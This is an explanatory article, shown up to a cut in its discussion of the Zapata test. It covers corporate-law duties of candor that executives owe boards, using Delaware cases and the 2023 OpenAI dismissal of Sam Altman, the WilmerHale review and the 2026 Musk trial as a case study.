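# How AI Company Boards Should Investigate Allegations That Executives Lack Candor

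## What a lack of candor is, and why a board must investigate it differently

A company's board of directors supervises the business. It appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Most directors work mainly elsewhere. They meet a few times a year, read what managers send them, ask questions and vote. The executive's part in this arrangement is to be candid, which means telling the board, fully and accurately, what it needs to know to do its job. An executive can breach this duty by lying, telling a half-truth or keeping quiet.

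An allegation that a chief executive lacks candor is hard to check because directors usually check facts by asking the chief executive. Boards of all kinds of companies face this problem. The best-known case among AI companies is OpenAI, whose directors cited a lack of candor as their reason for dismissing Sam Altman in 2023. The rules come mostly from ordinary company law, which in the United States largely means the law of Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated. The leading cases concern a publisher, a small-town bank and a consulting firm.

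### How information reaches directors

*Private Ordering and Improving Information Flow to the Board of Directors* (O'Hare, 2019) describes how a large American public company informs its board. The board typically meets eight times a year, and some days before each meeting the directors receive a "board book" of 200 to 300 pages. The general counsel (the company's chief lawyer) or the company secretary usually assembles the book, with substantial help from the chief financial officer. The chief executive reviews it before it goes out, and so has the final say over what directors read. At nearly half of large companies, the chief executive also chaired the board. Meetings most commonly lasted three to five hours, which left limited time for anything else.

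Directors could go around the chief executive and talk to staff, but few companies arrange for it. O'Hare read the governance guidelines of the fifty largest American companies and found three that committed to setting up informal contact between directors and officers. Walmart's guidelines gave directors free access to employees but expected them to keep the chief executive informed of such conversations "as appropriate". This is courteous in ordinary times, but a director who does it while quietly checking the chief executive's account would alert the chief executive to the inquiry.

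Officers often keep things from boards for mundane reasons. In one survey that O'Hare cites, senior officers at more than 42 percent of the responding companies had received no advice from company lawyers about their duties as officers, so some may not know that they owe the board anything. Others delay reporting bad news in the hope that it improves. Some chief executives see the board as an obstacle and withhold information to keep it from interfering. Junior officers fear losing their jobs if they go over the chief executive's head. And people who are committing fraud don't report it. A page missing from a board book is consistent with any of these explanations, so the board has good reason to investigate before drawing conclusions.

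### Four ways to mislead a board

Suppose an AI company is about to release a new model, and its board has asked for a safety test by an outside laboratory first.

The chief executive might tell the directors that the laboratory has finished its test when the test has not begun. An investigator can check this statement against the facts. It is harder to determine what the executive knew when speaking, because an executive who was honestly mistaken would have said the same thing.

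A misleading half-truth contains nothing false. For example, an executive might tell the board that the laboratory approved the model in March, but not that it found a fault in April and withdrew the approval. A director who checks the claim will find a letter from March that confirms it, and may end up more reassured than before.

When an executive withholds information, there is no statement to check. Suppose intruders copy a model's files in May, the executive learns of it within a week, and the June board book omits it. To show a lack of candor, an investigator must establish what the executive knew and when, what reached the board, and that the board needed the missing information. The usual defenses are that reporting the theft was someone else's job or that it looked minor at the time, and sometimes these are true.

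Finally, the executive might tell different people incompatible things. For example, he or she might tell the head of safety that the board insists on a July release, then tell the board that the head of safety picked July. Each story is plausible, so neither listener has a reason to write it down, and they won't notice the contradiction until they discuss it with each other. Of the four kinds of conduct, this is probably the easiest to explain away as a misunderstanding, because the evidence may be only two people's memories of two conversations.

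### The duty to inform the board

Officers, the senior managers who run a company day to day, are fiduciaries, which means they must put the company's interests ahead of their own. In *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court explicitly held for the first time that officers owe the same duties of care and loyalty as directors. The case concerned First Niles, the parent of a one-branch savings bank in Ohio, whose board had decided to look for a buyer. According to the shareholders who sued, the chief executive, William Stephens, wanted to keep his job and never sent one bidder the documents it had requested. Management told the board there had been a problem only after the bidder withdrew.

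No trial had tested that story, and at this stage the court had to accept the facts alleged in the complaint as true. On those facts, it found a plausible claim of disloyalty against Stephens and against the treasurer, Lawrence Safarek, who needed Stephens's goodwill to keep his job and was "in no position to act independently". Anyone who investigates a chief executive will meet many people like Safarek, who know what happened but depend on the chief executive for their jobs.

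Officers are also agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often consult, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control. Under Section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows, has reason to know or should know, if the agent has reason to know that the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. The duty does not cover facts that the agent could not reveal without violating a superior duty to someone else. Ignorance is only a partial excuse, because the duty extends to facts the agent should know. The duty also depends partly on what the principal would want, so a board can make it more specific in advance by writing down what it expects to be told.

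It is not certain that Delaware's courts will hold officers to section 8.11. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo!* (2016), a shareholder alleged that Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, had asked a board committee to approve a large pay package while withholding the name, position and qualifications of the man she wanted to hire. Yahoo argued that the shareholder had shown no credible basis to infer wrongdoing. Vice Chancellor Laster, a trial judge, relied on section 8.11, wrote that officers must give directors the information they need to perform their roles, and found enough evidence to let the shareholder inspect company records. He did not find that Mayer had breached a duty.

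O'Hare doubts that the ruling settles much. On her reading, Delaware judges have condemned silence toward a board only when it was part of a disloyal act: self-dealing, taking an opportunity that belonged to the company, or covering up a fraud. Directors have no general duty to tell their colleagues everything they know, and under *Gantler* officers owe the same duties as directors. The Yahoo decision also came in a summary proceeding over access to records, where neither side had argued the agency point.

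Later rulings have moved somewhat against her. In 2020 the state's highest court described candor as an unremitting duty of directors and officers, though again in a case about personal gain. In January 2023, in a suit over sexual harassment at McDonald's, a trial judge held that officers have a duty of oversight. That duty includes reporting credible warning signs upward, according to Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non Director Corporate Officers*. But the judge was again Laster, who therefore wrote both of the broadest statements of the duty, and he dismissed the McDonald's suit five weeks later. A fair reading is that executives breach their duty if they hide a personal stake or known wrongdoing from the board, but may or may not breach it if they merely keep the board underinformed about the business.

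A company can close much of this gap itself. O'Hare proposes a bylaw requiring the chief executive and the chief financial officer to tell the board promptly whatever it needs to manage the company, and she notes that an employment contract could contain the same duty. Such a duty would also help when the allegation is against the chief executive. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template statute, requires officers to pass material information to whomever they report to. The chief executive reports to the board, but other senior managers generally report to the chief executive, so the ordinary duty requires the best-informed witnesses to report only to the person accused.

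### When silence deceives a board

Delaware's harshest decision on executives who mislead their own directors is the state Supreme Court's *Mills Acquisition Co. v. Macmillan, Inc.* (1989). In 1988, the publisher Macmillan was up for auction. The two bidders were the British publisher Robert Maxwell and the buyout firm KKR, whose plan would have given Macmillan's senior managers up to a fifth of the new company. On the evening of September 26, with both bids in, Macmillan's chief executive, Edward Evans, telephoned KKR and revealed that Maxwell had offered "$89, all cash". Macmillan's president, William Reilly, was in the room. KKR's representative realized the call was improper and ended it. KKR raised its bid ten minutes before the midnight deadline.

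The next day a banker assured the board that both sides had received identical information. Evans and Reilly knew this was false but said nothing, and the board chose KKR. The directors could not have learned of the call from their own papers. KKR revealed it two days later in a securities filing.

The justices found the call material because it gave KKR every crucial element of Maxwell's offer, both price and form, while Maxwell had no such information about KKR's. Evans's side had argued that the call was innocent and in any case immaterial, since Maxwell could have offered more in a further round of bidding. The trial judge had likewise treated the flaws in the auction as material only if they had deterred a higher bid. The justices called the executives' silence in the boardroom "a fraud upon the board". When a board makes decisions under such deception, those decisions lose their usual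 legal protection, and the people harmed by the breach can ask a court to undo them.

Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, and the Delaware Supreme Court reasoned that they do so on the presumption that the reports are accurate and complete. The court still called Macmillan's directors "torpid, if not supine" because they had left the auction to Evans and the advisers he had picked. If a court judges passive directors that harshly, a board that has received a specific, credible allegation would struggle to argue that it kept trusting the executive's reports in good faith.

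The Delaware Supreme Court's *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (2020) is closer to the cases a modern board is likely to face, because the directors already knew part of the truth. John Haley ran Towers Watson, a consulting firm, and was negotiating its merger with Willis, an insurance broker. His board knew that he would lead the combined company and would presumably earn more. According to the complaint, it did not know that ValueAct, an investment fund and large Willis shareholder, had shown him a pay proposal after the companies signed the merger agreement. Under that proposal, his long-term equity pay over three years might rise from about $24 million to more than $140 million. Towers shareholders disliked the merger, so Haley renegotiated a special dividend for them. It rose from $4.87 to $10 a share, which the plaintiffs say was the least that would get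 the deal through.

Both sides agreed that the plaintiffs had to show that Haley had a material interest of his own in the deal, that he failed to disclose it to the board, and that a reasonable director would have considered it significant in evaluating the deal. An executive's interest is material if the money would likely have swayed that particular person. Information is material to directors if it is relevant and "of a magnitude to be important to directors" as they take care over a decision. For shareholders, the standard is instead whether a reasonable shareholder would probably consider the fact important in deciding how to vote.

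Haley argued that the proposal was not binding and that disclosing it would not have added much to what the board knew about his conflict. The majority replied that he still had to tell the board that the conflict had deepened, especially with the merger in doubt. It also gave weight to testimony from the director who chaired the pay committee that he would have wanted to know. Justice Vaughn accepted the same legal principles but dissented on the facts. He noted that the board knew Haley stood to gain and let him negotiate anyway. He also noted that the director had said only that he would have wanted to know that Haley was "discussing his compensation", and it was unclear whether that covered sitting through a presentation and sending a thank-you note. The court was deciding only whether the suit could go forward, and it expressly made no finding that Haley had put his interests first.

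The dissent is worth an investigator's time. Directors who have fallen out with a chief executive will readily say that they would have wanted to know something. That answer is much stronger evidence if the question specifies the fact and the date, and if the director can point to a decision the fact was relevant to.

Both cases involved executives with money at stake, but many allegations at AI companies don't. A chief executive may hide a failed safety test to keep a launch date, without seeking private profit. The closest authority is a 2009 ruling about the insurer AIG, which O'Hare quotes. The trial court said that a fraud on the board typically involves insiders who conceal either wrongdoing, their own or other insiders', or information that they fear the independent directors would use to act against the insiders' wishes. The last category seems to cover the hidden safety test, but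 this is a trial court's description of what such frauds typically involve, and it is weaker support than *Macmillan*.

### Dismissal needs no proof of misconduct

A board that no longer believes its chief executive can usually dismiss them. Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, a principal may revoke an agent's authority "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. But if the board dismisses an executive "without cause", meaning without relying on misconduct that the contract lists, the executive normally keeps the severance the contract promises.

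Courts give boards room to fire an executive without cause. McDonald's directors fired their chief executive without cause after learning of his inappropriate relationship with a subordinate, and stockholders sued them. The Delaware trial court found that the complaint did not support an inference that the directors had breached their duties by firing him that way (Sherry, 2023). It dismissed the suit on March 1, 2023 (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*, 2023).

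A board that doubts an executive's word still has reason to investigate, partly because the allegation may be wrong. It may come from a rival or from a subordinate who heard half a conversation, and the executive may have an answer that nobody has asked for. The board cannot supervise someone whose word it doubts, and months of lawyers' interviews will not restore the trust. That is enough to justify a dismissal, but it is a weaker reason to skip the investigation.

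Directors also need a record of how they decided. Delaware's business judgment rule, the presumption that directors acted on an informed basis and in good faith, protects a dismissal like other business decisions, but a board can lose that protection by failing to inform itself. A board also can't safely claim diligence that it didn't exercise, and if it announces a dismissal "after a thorough review," it should expect to be asked for that review. In *Gantler*, the First Niles directors told shareholders that they had rejected a merger offer after "careful deliberations," but the plaintiffs alleged that the directors had voted it down without discussion. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the phrase was materially misleading if that allegation was true.

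To withhold severance or unvested stock, a company generally has to show conduct that meets the contract's definition of cause, and a board's loss of confidence in an executive rarely meets it. The sums can be large. Yahoo's chief operating officer, whose hiring gave rise to the *Amalgamated* case, left after fourteen months with nearly $60 million in cash and stock.

Another reason to investigate is that employees, investors and regulators can then check, at least roughly, who examined what and what the investigators found. They cannot check a statement like "We no longer trusted him," which describes only the directors' state of mind. Being able to check matters most when the executive is popular and the directors are little known.

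### Hybrid companies and some terms

Several AI developers are hybrid companies, in which a nonprofit or a purpose trust controls, or partly controls, the business. In the simplest version, a nonprofit whose board owes its duties to a charitable mission controls a company that employs the staff, sells the products and takes investors' money. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors or holds the deciding votes, while investors have rights to a share of the profits but limited say. In the trust version, trustees with no financial stake choose some or all of the directors. OpenAI was under a nonprofit board's control when that board dismissed Altman, as Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024).

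A board's mission changes what candor requires. Information is material to directors if it matters to their decisions, and directors with a mission have more kinds of decisions to make. A three-week delay in a safety test might matter little to a board that looks after returns but be decisive for one that must judge whether a release serves the public. A nonprofit also has no shareholders who could sue over a deceived board, so outside oversight falls largely to state attorneys general.

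In an ordinary company, shareholders can bring a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers. Any recovery goes to the company. The McDonald's case was a derivative suit. When some directors have a conflict of interest, the board can hand the matter to a special committee, a small group of directors who don't. If the committee investigates a derivative suit and asks the court to dismiss it, Delaware judges apply the two-step Zapata test. Under attorney-client privilege, confidential communications made to get legal advice need not be disclosed. This covers much of what an investigation's lawyers hear and write. The privilege normally belongs to the company, not to the executive or anyone else the lawyers interview.

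## The OpenAI case: the 2023 dismissal, the outside review and the 2026 testimony

In the autumn of 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three worked elsewhere and held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University research center. Because these outsiders made up only half the board, they needed the vote of Brockman or Sutskever, who both worked with Altman every day, to be sure of a majority against him.

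### How the doubts reached the directors

Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal. He also said he had spent months gathering evidence of what he considered a pattern of deception and poor management, according to Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Toner testified that one starting point for the decision was Sutskever reaching out to confide some of his concerns, Click2Houston (2026) reported.

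Sutskever wrote in a memo to the board that Altman pitted executives against one another and showed a "consistent pattern of lying" that was damaging trust and productivity at the company, as Fortune (2026) reported from the trial. Much of that concerns how Altman treated his managers. A chief executive who gives two executives incompatible stories may be a bad manager without having told the board anything false. The conduct involves candor toward directors if they relied on one of those stories, or on an executive whom Altman had misled. The board later publicly accused Altman of lacking candor with the board itself, a narrower charge that needs its own evidence.

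The directors also had a second memo. In October 2025 a federal judge upheld an order that Sutskever hand over "the Brockman memo", and wrote that the board had reviewed it before firing Altman (MLex, 2025). *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (MLex, 2025) reports that until Sutskever's deposition (his sworn questioning before trial), the public knew only that the memo was "self-deleting", and Musk's lawyers had no reason to think a copy survived. MLex's earlier notice describes Brockman as the memo's author, while its later one describes him as the subject.

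Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found the rival company Anthropic, had kept notes too. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the New Yorker reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who called the staff memos, including Amodei's and Sutskever's, "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". One of the older complaints dates from 2019, when Microsoft was about to invest. Amodei's chief safety demand was a charter clause requiring OpenAI to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building advanced AI safely, and to give that rival its resources. Tech Brew reported that, as the deal closed, he discovered Microsoft could veto any such merger. Amodei would obviously have wanted to know this, but it is less clear who should have told him and whether anyone hid it on purpose.

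Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified that several incidents had made her doubt Altman's candor. One was a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company that had not shown that its technology worked at scale. Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest in Helion. Wang reported that they disclosed it and did not vote, but Zilis still thought the deal came "super out of left field". She may have been right about the deal, but the episode is weak evidence of a lack of candor, because boards normally ask executives with a conflict to disclose it and stay out of the vote.

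Zilis was an awkward witness on this subject. She had worked for Elon Musk, the OpenAI co-founder who was suing the company, and had four children with him. She did not tell Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father of the first two until July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. She testified that the relationship did not affect her conduct as a director.

### Five days in November

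On November 17, 2023, the board announced that Altman was leaving. OpenAI (2023) wrote that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The board gave no example. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an executive.

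Brockman quit the same day. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), three senior researchers followed: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating AI risks; and Szymon Sidor, who had worked there for seven years. Hundreds of employees then signed an open letter asking the board to rehire Altman and Brockman, Fortune (2024) reported.

Investors also favored Altman. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, backed him openly. Nadella later denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement and testified that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity and made contingency plans to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff. The venture firm Thrive put an investment on hold and suggested it would close the deal only if Altman returned, according to eDiscovery Today (2026), a legal technology blog. That gave employees a financial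 reason to want him back.

The board's own side then divided. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, whom the board had just appointed, moved to rehire Altman, and that Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Sutskever also signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He said at trial that he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed. That reason for reversing the dismissal does not contradict anything in his memo. When lawyers asked him about the memo in 2026, he confirmed that he had written it.

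On November 21, four days after the announcement, OpenAI decided to rehire Altman. He confirmed to staff on November 29 that he was returning. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member remaining from the old board. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat.

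The open letter is good evidence that the staff wanted Altman to run OpenAI but poor evidence about his candor, since few signers could have known what he had told the directors. But the board had asked the staff to accept the loss of a popular chief executive on the basis of one sentence, which neither they nor the investors could check.

### The new board orders a review

In a joint message to staff with Taylor, Altman wrote that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would oversee an independent review, among other tasks, and that he looked forward to "working closely with them on these crucial steps". Taylor promised "an independent committee of the Board". By December 8 the committee consisted of Taylor and Summers. D'Angelo, who had been on the board that dismissed Altman on November 17, was not a member, so neither committee member had to judge their own decision.

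However, Taylor and Summers had joined the board through the settlement that brought Altman back. eDiscovery Today reported that Altman coordinated with Nadella to select them. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, said during the trial that Nadella had been instrumental in choosing the new board. Altman's message to staff supports part of this account: he thanked Taylor and Summers for putting "their lives on hold" during the crisis. He also thanked Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo for helping to reach the settlement, so the old directors evidently had some say. At a minimum, Altman took part in the negotiations that put his reviewers on the board.

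The committee interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, with Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin leading the work. By then Altman had been back in charge for more than a week. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* reports that pressure from employees and investors returned Altman to his job and all but one of the original directors lost their seats before the investigation began. The committee was therefore deciding whether to endorse a reinstatement that had already happened, and a finding against Altman would have meant a second crisis.

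*An OA update*, a blog post from the end of the review, quotes the journalist Eric Newcomer, who found it odd that OpenAI's communications staff were making "very pro Altman statements" before the investigation had finished. This is commentary rather than reporting, but it raises a real problem, because employees who read such statements might reasonably guess which answers the company hoped to hear.

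### What WilmerHale found

OpenAI announced the end of WilmerHale's review on March 8, 2024, three months after hiring the firm. WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with members of the prior board, its advisers, executives and others. It examined the management and governance issues that people had raised with the prior board, and others it identified itself. OpenAI published the findings as a summary of a few paragraphs.

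WilmerHale's central finding was that "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the prior board had led to the dismissal. The firm also concluded that the board's statement of November 17, which said Altman had not been consistently candid, accurately recounted the board's decision and reasons. This second finding means that the directors meant what they wrote, but it leaves open whether they were right about Altman.

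WilmerHale also found that the decision was not prompted by concerns about product safety or security, the pace of OpenAI's AI work, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. The directors had believed that removing Altman would ease internal management problems, and they had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. Taylor told reporters that the review had found that the old board acted in good faith, and he called the affair "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODAloop (2024).

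WilmerHale criticized how the old board had handled the dismissal. The directors had acted on "an abridged timeframe", had not warned key stakeholders, had made no full inquiry, and had given Altman no opportunity to address their concerns. These findings seem at odds with the "deliberative review process" in the November announcement, which the firm had just described as accurate. They can both be true if the directors deliberated at length among themselves about what Sutskever had brought them, but an outsider would probably have taken "review process" to mean more than that.

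WilmerHale found that the prior board had acted "within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The committee recommended that the board endorse the rehiring, and the board expressed its full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of Instacart. OpenAI also announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, new board committees and an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

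### What "did not mandate removal" leaves open

Very little conduct obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive, and directors can keep even one who has misled them if they think the company is better off with him. So the phrase "did not mandate removal" fits at least three different conclusions. WilmerHale may have found that Altman was candid and the directors had misunderstood him. It may have found that he misled them over matters too small to require his dismissal. Or it may have left the particular accusations unresolved, because it didn't need to resolve them to decide whether the board had the power to act.

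A reader more favorable to Altman could answer that deliberate lies to a board would surely mandate removal, so WilmerHale must not have found any. That inference is fair if the firm used "mandate" loosely, to mean something like "justify in the eyes of any sensible director". But OpenAI did not publish the standard the firm applied, which could have come from Altman's contract, nonprofit law or the lawyers' own judgment. The public finding that the dismissal was within the board's discretion shows only that the directors were allowed to act.

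OpenAI also did not list the statements the directors had doubted. If WilmerHale compared each one with what Altman knew at the time, the public has not seen the results. The published findings mostly concern the old board's motives, procedure, expectations and legal powers, and only the last half-sentence judges Altman's conduct.

### Briefings or a written report

Accounts conflict on whether WilmerHale wrote a full report. In March 2024, OODAloop said that the lawyers had "submitted their report" and that OpenAI had published a summary in its place. In 2026, eDiscovery Today and Tech Brew said the review had produced no written report, and eDiscovery Today added that there had been only oral briefings. Both were relaying the New Yorker's investigation, so their accounts are not independent of each other.

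OpenAI's own account fits the later version better. The company wrote that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times" on the review's progress and conclusions, and it mentioned no document apart from the summary. When Musk asked the judge in 2026 to keep the review out of his trial, he attached five exhibits: draft board resolutions, the press release, two sets of emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. None was a full report. The absence of one is weak evidence, since OpenAI could have withheld a report as privileged. Still, there is probably no full written report, and OODAloop probably used "report" for whatever the lawyers delivered.

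The committee heard the findings from the lawyers, while the public received the summary. OpenAI did not state whether WilmerHale also briefed the rest of the board. Until the new directors joined, the board consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and two of the three made up the committee. Taylor announced that the directors, who were following the committee's recommendation, had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders.

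Summers left the board in November 2025 over his ties to Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*). If the findings were only oral, Taylor is the only current director who heard them as a committee member. A director who joined later and wanted to know what WilmerHale had concluded about a particular conversation would have to ask him or the lawyers, and the answer might depend on whether anyone had kept notes.

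### Candor on trial

A lawsuit about something else made the accusations public. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman, Brockman and the company had betrayed its nonprofit mission. He started with 26 claims, but OpenAI (2026) told the court before trial that four remained against it and its executives: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud. Only the first two reached the jury, along with a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. The court had earlier dismissed three derivative claims because Musk had no standing to sue on the nonprofit's behalf.

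None of this required anyone to decide whether Altman had misled his board in 2023, but the dismissal came up at trial because it bore on whether jurors should believe him. In July 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce documents about it, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). At trial, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

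The jurors heard the accusations but were not told about the independent review. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but barred defense witnesses from saying that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She wrote that OpenAI could not "bolster its position" with the review because that would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". Musk had objected to "selective privilege disclosures", among other things, presumably because OpenAI had published the conclusions it liked while keeping the evidence behind them confidential. For similar reasons, the judge barred testimony on what the attorneys general of California and Delaware had decided about OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

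Toner testified by video that there had been "no one single cause" for the dismissal. The directors had discussed among themselves "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to board oversight. In prerecorded testimony shown to jurors, a former director who had voted to remove Altman, probably McCauley, said that a pattern of lies had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). Witnesses also described alleged dishonesty toward senior managers, including Murati, who had stepped into Altman's job in November 2023 and then helped to bring him back.

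It is difficult for an outsider to assess "a pattern" without the instances. Toner had supplied one in the 2024 interview that Hetzner reported, when she said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Taylor and Summers answered that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They also regretted that Toner was revisiting matters that the WilmerHale review had examined thoroughly. Their answer on ChatGPT is an argument that the launch looked too minor at the time for Altman to tell the directors, and it does not deny that they learned of it from Twitter. A board with a public mission might reasonably disagree that the launch was too minor to report. This exchange is more useful than most of the testimony about character because each side made claims that an investigator could check.

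Altman testified on May 12, 2026. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he replied, "I believe so," and that when Molo said business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, he answered that he had "heard people say that". Altman called himself honest, said there had been "misunderstandings", criticized how the directors had handled his removal, and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He described the events of 2023 as an "incredible betrayal".

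His denial is about intent, but an executive can mislead a board without trying to. Under the agency standard described earlier, an officer must pass on material facts that he should have known, so good intentions would not answer every version of the charge. Altman also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. If so, nobody had put them all to him in two and a half years, despite a law firm's review and a lawsuit. That would be a serious gap, and it began when the old board decided to dismiss him before asking for his side.

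Taylor testified after Sutskever and Nadella. He has based his defense of Altman on the committee's work. The review found a loss of trust, and he and his colleagues, knowing its findings, concluded unanimously that Altman should lead. The judge's order barred him from citing an independent investigation by a prominent law firm to the jury as support for that view. He had been chair since Altman's return, so he could speak about how Altman had dealt with the new board, but he had not been a director when the disputed conversations took place.

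Many of the witnesses had something at stake. Sutskever estimated his holding in OpenAI at about $7 billion, which gave him a reason to protect the company, but he had also left to start his own AI company, which perhaps gave him a reason to hurt it. Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the settlement. These interests make the witnesses' later recollections less valuable than whatever they wrote down in 2023, though not necessarily wrong.

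Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit governance. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer said that a board cannot accept such conduct, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. His opinion was based on facts that Molo hoped to prove, so it is not evidence that Altman did these things. OpenAI called its own experts in reply, including the Harvard law professor John Coates, who said that Schizer was repeatedly wrong, particularly about OpenAI's dealings with its for-profit arm and with Microsoft.

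Molo's hypothetical does show how a hurried reader could misread WilmerHale's finding about safety. The firm found that concern about product safety had not driven the dismissal. But directors who caught an executive in a false statement about a safety review might stop trusting the executive even if they had no worries about the model.

### The verdict

Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into two phases. Jurors would first consider whether the defendants were liable, and she alone would then decide on remedies. The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind her, though she had said she would very likely follow it, as Wang reported.

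On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims as untimely, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, and Fortune (2026) reported that they did not rule on the merits.

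The verdict therefore did not resolve whether Altman had been candid with the board. OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk occurred before certain cutoff dates, which The American Bazaar gave as August 5, 2021, for the first count, August 5, 2022, for the second and November 14, 2021, for the third. All three dates fall more than a year before the board dismissed Altman, so jurors could reach their verdict regardless of whether they believed Sutskever or Altman about 2023.

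Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, arguing that the ruling set a precedent "to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge had already said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. The use of an advisory jury, which is unusual, could complicate the appeal because such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a reviewing court, the law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). Even if Musk won the appeal completely, it would revive claims about charitable promises, which a court could decide without ruling on what Altman told his directors.

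### The choices at each step

Two groups of directors looked into Altman's candor within five months, and they made nearly opposite choices.

| Step | The old board, autumn 2023 | The new board's committee, December 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | The directors themselves, relying heavily on Sutskever, an executive who also took part in the decision | Taylor and Summers, who joined the board in the settlement that returned Altman, with WilmerHale |
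| Scope | A "pattern of behavior": honesty, candor and resistance to oversight | The events around the dismissal, issues raised with the old board, and others that WilmerHale identified |
| Records | Sutskever's memo and a memo about Brockman | More than 30,000 documents |
| Witnesses | Sutskever and the directors' own experience; no chance for Altman to respond | Dozens of interviews, with former directors, executives, advisers and others |
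| Report | A short public statement without examples | Oral briefings to the committee and a short public summary; probably no full written report |
| Timing | Dismissal first, without a full inquiry | Three months, starting after Altman was already back as chief executive |

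## Who should investigate: independent directors and independent lawyers

A board that investigates its chief executive usually has to pick investigators who know the executive, and some may owe the executive a job, an investment or a board seat. At OpenAI, both committee members had joined the board in the settlement that reinstated Altman. Delaware judges have dealt with a similar problem since 1981, in cases about directors who investigate lawsuits against other directors.

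### The Zapata test

A shareholder who wants to bring a derivative suit must normally ask the board to sue first. Judges waive that requirement if at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially, and the shareholder then runs the suit. The board can then regain control only by appointing a special litigation committee (SLC), whose members investigate the claims and decide whether the company should pursue, settle or end them.

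In *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981), a shareholder sued ten officers and directors, including the whole board. According to Quimbee's summary of the case for law students, two new outside directors then joined the board, which appointed only those two to investigate. They decided against the suit, and the company asked the court to dismiss it. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that a committee could end a suit this way, but only after a two-step review by the trial judge.

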